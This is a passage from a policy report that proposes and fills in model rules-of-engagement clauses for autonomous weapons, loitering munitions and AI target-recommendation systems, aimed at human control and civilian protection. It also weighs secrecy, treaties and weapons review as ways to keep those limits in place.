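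Reading a score aloud could make an officer trust it too much. A score of 0.95 can correspond to a 28% chance that the target is military, as in the earlier example of rare targets. The operator should also report how often the system has been right about such targets in that area. A larger limitation is that these procedures are written for systems in which a person approves each recommendation, so they are of little use for a munition that searches by itself.

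The same article recommends that the Australian military publish a standard for every combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI. It doesn't provide a standard for any of the 45 combinations. Many could share a standard, but the number of rules could still grow quickly.

### A clause list

The twelve clauses below are original to this report and draw on these proposals, other published sources and the failures described in earlier sections. No military has adopted them. They use the format of the San Remo Handbook by Cole and colleagues, with SPECIFY marking each blank. The Handbook leaves numbers from 150 upward spare, so the clauses form a Series 150. A drafter using another guide, such as the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, could keep the wording and change the numbers.

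Most Handbook measures permit or prohibit an action. The clauses for autonomous systems usually also name the person who must act, so that an investigator can tell who breached them. For the same reason, they bind people and not machines, whether a force issues them separately or adds them to its ordinary ROE.

Colonel Ryan Bell's *Navigating the Minefield* contains the most specific proposal on link loss, and most of the limits on targets, area and time come from the ICRC.

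| Rule | Sample wording | Source | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 A, activation | The operator may activate (SPECIFY system) only after (SPECIFY commander) approves this launch or period of use. | "Retained" rules in Cole and colleagues | Staff treat a general permission as approval for an attack that nobody assessed. |
| 150 B, target profile | The operator may use only (SPECIFY profile and version), which covers (SPECIFY military equipment). | ICRC | The weapon attacks civilian vehicles that resemble its targets. |
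| 150 C, operating limits | The commander must set (SPECIFY area), (SPECIFY minutes) and (SPECIFY number of attacks) before activation. | ICRC | The search outlasts the commander's information, or one fault causes many attacks. |
| 150 D, human role | (SPECIFY person) must assess the target (SPECIFY before activation or before each attack), using (SPECIFY independent evidence). | Lieber Institute; The Cove | An officer approves whatever the software recommends. |
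| 150 E, link loss | The operator may activate the system only if, after (SPECIFY seconds) without contact, it will (SPECIFY stop, return or search for a set time). | *Navigating the Minefield* | A jammed weapon keeps searching when nobody can correct it. |
| 150 F, surrender and wounds | Nobody may set the system to target people. Anyone who learns that a target's crew is surrendering or wounded must halt the attack if possible. | ICRC | The weapon kills someone whose raised hands its sensors read as a threat. |
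| 150 G, self-defence | A commander may depart from rules A to E to defend people from imminent attack, but must report it within (SPECIFY minutes). Nobody may set an uncrewed system to defend itself except against (SPECIFY). | Cole and colleagues | A crew under attack hesitates, or an empty boat fires on a fisherman. |
| 150 H, suspension | The commander must suspend use when (SPECIFY events) occur. | ICRC; CNAS | The force relies on an assessment that is no longer true. |
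| 150 I, software changes | Approval ends when anyone changes software that selects targets, until (SPECIFY officer) accepts new test results. | Lieber Institute; The Cove | A unit uses an overnight update that nobody told it about. |
| 150 J, records | The operator must send (SPECIFY records) to (SPECIFY office) within (SPECIFY hours). Nobody may delete them without approval from (SPECIFY authority). | The Cove | An inquiry cannot establish who knew what. |
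| 150 K, unexpected behaviour | Anyone who sees unexpected behaviour must tell (SPECIFY officer), who must warn all users of that software within (SPECIFY minutes). | Lieber Institute; CNAS | Other units repeat the same mistake. |
| 150 L, legal advice | The commander must consult (SPECIFY legal adviser) before (SPECIFY first use, new target type or new area). | Lieber Institute | The adviser first hears of the problem seconds before an attack. |

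A clause left blank must not give an operator permission to use an autonomous weapon. The San Remo Handbook makes some series compulsory in every set of ROE, even if the drafter chooses a rule that only forbids the activity. A force with autonomous weapons should make Series 150 compulsory too. Under the Handbook's approach, an unfilled clause would give the operator no authority. Under American ROE, it would not restrict the operator, so a US version would need an opening sentence that forbids activation until a commander has filled every blank.

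The target-profile rule requires knowing about local civilians as well as the enemy. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it would amount to an indiscriminate attack. The officer who fills in the profile therefore has to ask which local vehicles look like the target and whether rain, darkness or enemy deception changes what the sensors detect.

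Series 31 of the Handbook already lets a drafter require several kinds of identification at once, such as thermal imaging and sound. It also lets the drafter ban the use of information from a named force or source. In the earlier coalition example, country B could use that ban to stop its munitions from attacking targets on country A's unchecked list.

The surrender rule partly repeats existing law, which is a normal use of ROE. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* notes that commanders may issue ROE to reinforce legal principles, such as the protection of religious property. The ban on targeting people goes further than many states accept. A state could delete this ban, but its lawyers would then have to explain how the weapon recognises someone who is surrendering.

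*Navigating the Minefield* treats holding fire as the general default when a weapon loses its communications link. It allows limited autonomy only in situations that commanders have examined before launch, and within strict limits on area and time. The sample rule follows this approach and offers three choices, none of which lets a jammed weapon engage new kinds of target.

The self-defence rule was the hardest to word because a captain under missile attack cannot wait for approval, but people can also claim self-defence too readily, as the ground commander did at Kunduz. Requiring a prompt report at least lets superiors know each time someone acts without approval, and they can ask why if they receive ten reports in a week.

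### Three cases with filled-in values

In the first of three invented cases, a destroyer expects a missile attack and has a gun that can fire automatically. In the second, a brigade is hunting one model of howitzer across 20 square kilometres of farmland under heavy enemy jamming. In the third, software at a headquarters recommends fixed military sites for air strikes. Real values would depend on test results and local conditions.

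| Rule | Ship's missile defence | Loitering munition under jamming | Target-recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The captain approves automatic mode for one four-hour watch. | The brigade commander approves each launch. | The head of targeting approves use of the software, and the air commander approves each strike. |
| Target profile | Objects approaching below 300 metres altitude at more than 200 metres per second | One howitzer model, profile version 4.2 | Fixed military sites, not vehicles or people |
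| Operating limits | Two kilometres around the ship, with no cap on attacks | 20 square kilometres and 40 minutes, with two launches before someone checks the results | Images less than 48 hours old, and 15 approvals per officer per shift |
| Human role | The captain checks air traffic before activation, and an operator watches. | The commander sees video of the area less than 30 minutes old. The operator can veto while contact lasts. | An analyst confirms how people use the site from a source the software did not use. |
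| Link loss | If the console fails, the crew cuts power to the gun. | After 15 seconds, the munition searches for ten more minutes, then flies to an empty field and deactivates. | If a data source fails, staff approve nothing that depends on it. |
| Surrender and wounds | Rarely relevant, since the targets are missiles | The operator aborts if a gun's crew is surrendering and contact still exists. | Staff watch live video before the strike where they can. |
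| Self-defence | The captain may switch to automatic at once and must report within 30 minutes. | The munition may not defend itself. | Staff may not label a planned strike self-defence to avoid the checks. |
| Suspension | Friendly aircraft come within 20 kilometres. | Civilians move into the area, or satellite navigation fails. | Staff find one civilian site listed as military. |
| Legal advice | Before the voyage, and before entering waters with busy air routes | Before the first launch in each new area | Before each new category of site, and for any site near a school or hospital |

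The other three rules, on software changes, records and unexpected behaviour, can use the same wording in all three cases, except for the named officers and the deadlines. A faulty update is dangerous whether the software fires a gun or fills a list, and other users need a warning in either case. The rule on target profiles also keeps its main requirement, a named version, although its contents differ completely.

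The human role changes most, mainly because the time available changes. A missile at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so the captain has to make the judgment beforehand. Airliners near an airport usually fly at less than 130 metres per second, which keeps them outside the profile, but a friendly fighter could match it, so automatic mode is suspended when friendly aircraft approach. CNAS notes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

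The ship's profile would also not cover a slow attack drone. At 50 metres per second, the drone needs 40 seconds to cross the same two kilometres. An operator could probably approve each shot in that time, so the captain could add a second profile with a stricter human role, and the same gun would then operate under two versions of the rule.

For the loitering munition, much of the protection for civilians comes from the link-loss value, which allows ten minutes without contact. Suppose six civilian vehicles an hour enter the area and the munition wrongly attacks 2% of them. By the earlier exposure formula, the expected number of wrongful attacks would be 0.02 in those ten minutes, compared with 0.08 in a full 40 minutes without contact. The rules limit launches instead of attacks because jammed munitions cannot share data on what they have hit. The brigade can enforce the launch limit by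 keeping the third munition on the launcher.

The headquarters case shows how much staff time such limits require. At 15 approvals per shift, reviewing the 1,000 or more targets of the first day in Iran would take at least 67 officer-shifts. Doing this in one day would require more than 20 officers on each of three shifts, but spreading it over the month before would require only two or three officers a day. The cap therefore mainly moves the review earlier, though someone would still have to do the shorter task of comparing recent images just before the strikes.

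An analyst who had to use a source outside the targeting software to confirm how people used the school building in Minab would have had a good chance of noticing the separate entrances or the play area. This requirement would not have guaranteed a correct decision about the school.

### Leaked rules and long rules

If the brigade's values leak, enemy howitzer crews can wait out the ten minutes, as with the 20-minute rule. Secrecy is only a partial answer. Cole and colleagues note that states generally classify ROE at the same level as the operation plan they support, but they made their handbook unclassified so that different countries could train with it. A force could likewise publish the wording of Series 150 and keep the values secret.

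It could also vary the numbers. Suppose the launcher picks a search time at random between five and 15 minutes, with every value equally likely. A crew that hides for ten minutes then has a 50% chance of emerging while the munition is still searching. To be safe, the crew would have to hide for 15 minutes. The average search time is still ten minutes, so the expected civilian exposure stays the same.

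Some rules work better if the enemy knows them. Soldiers who want to surrender, for example, need to know how to do it in a way the operator will recognise. An enemy who knows the rules might also fake surrender or hide howitzers among farm machinery, but the law of war already gives enemies a reason to do this by protecting civilians and people who surrender.

A more ordinary danger is that nobody reads the rules. Martins's *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces: A Matter of Training, Not Lawyering* argues that armies rely too much on a "legislative" way of controlling soldiers, which doesn't allow for the limits of human thinking under stress. The twelve clauses here, with dozens of blanks to fill in, also take this legislative approach.

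His criticism applies less to a brigade staff that has an hour to plan a launch than to a soldier at a checkpoint. It does apply to the operator, who should receive a card instead of the full text:

- Who approved this launch, and when does the approval end?
- Does the profile version on the screen match the approval?
- What are the area, time and launch limits?
- What will the munition do if it loses contact?
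- How do I stop it, and whom do I call?

The launcher can enforce part of this by blocking a launch while a field is empty. But hurried staff may then enter the maximum every time. Instructors could test for this by giving crews a small, busy area in an exercise and checking whether anyone shortens the search.

### When the enemy accepts no limits

The most serious objection is that limits on a weapon can get a force's own soldiers killed. *Navigating the Minefield* replies that autonomy without restraints produces unpredictable, brittle systems that an enemy can easily deceive, and that trust between people and machines is a more lasting advantage. This argument is plausible for badly tested weapons, but it does not address a reliable weapon that would have found its target just after its time limit expired.

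Suppose the munition has a 60% chance of finding a howitzer in 40 minutes and a 30% chance in ten. If jamming starts at launch every time, 20 launches would find about six howitzers instead of 12. The other six could keep shelling the brigade. The brigade could send more munitions, and if the searches are independent, three ten-minute flights would find a howitzer about 66% of the time.

But three flights add up to 30 minutes of searching, so civilians would be almost as exposed as during one long flight. The shorter limit protects them mainly if someone checks the area again between launches. Without those checks, a brigade would pay for more munitions and gain little safety. A commander who cannot get new video could reasonably ask a superior to extend the time, and a reasonable superior might agree in empty country and refuse near a village.

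Work's warning that commanders may turn to unguided weapons also applies to tight limits. Work also cites an analysis of Afghanistan which found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused came from misidentified targets, and that people made most of those misidentifications. A commander should therefore compare the likely harm from the munition with the likely harm from whatever the brigade would use instead.

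The law of war still applies when an enemy ignores it, but most of the numbers in Series 150 are policy, and a government may loosen them within the law. This is partly why the self-defence rule lets a captain act first and why the ship has no cap on attacks.

### Rules that can change overnight

A government can change its ROE in response to battlefield pressure, which Vestner counts as an advantage. This also lets the authority that set a limit remove it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, though lower commanders cannot.

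According to *Navigating the Minefield*, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that drone strikes would not harm civilians, and it required high-level approval for strikes outside active war zones. The Trump administration later relaxed some of these restrictions.

Putting a rule into a treaty helps less than one might hope. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The United States had supported such rules, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way.

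The treaty did not prevent the conduct it banned, but it gave the court a standard by which to judge the admiral. A rule is more likely to survive if several bodies would have to abandon it at the same time. Some protections therefore belong outside ROE.

### What belongs in law, review and design

Law should contain the limits that no commander or minister may waive to gain an advantage. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the strongest candidate, if states can agree on it. A ban adopted as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would be much harder to drop than one issued as an order. A party may leave that convention only after a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict ends. National law could also require a force to preserve attack records and report any loosening of the limits to a parliamentary committee,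 in secret if necessary.

Following ROE also does not satisfy the whole legal duty of precaution. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. An operator who sees a school bus must try to stop the munition, even one that is within every limit on the ROE card.

Weapons review should set the limits that ROE may not exceed. If testers tested the howitzer profile for 40 minutes over open farmland, a commander could shorten the search but could not send the munition into a town or extend the search to three hours without another review. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful in any setting if nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain its effects, so better ROE could not make it lawful.

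The American directive is a weak source of such values. In an annotated edition from CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, notes that training and doctrine once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The 2023 text improved the existing requirement on time by adding geographic area. But "sufficient" leaves reviewers a lot of discretion, so they should record the tested area, time and surroundings as figures.

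Engineers have to build in the functions that the clauses assume. A munition without a receiver cannot respond to an order to abort. The weapon also needs an independent timer and a log that the unit cannot switch off.

A headquarters that wants looser rules may also control the engineers. One safeguard is to let commanders lower the limits at the launcher but not raise them beyond the reviewed values. Raising them further would require a new software file digitally signed by the test authority, which should not report to the commander who wants the change. A determined government could replace the head of that authority, but that would take longer than ordering the change by message, and more people would know about it.
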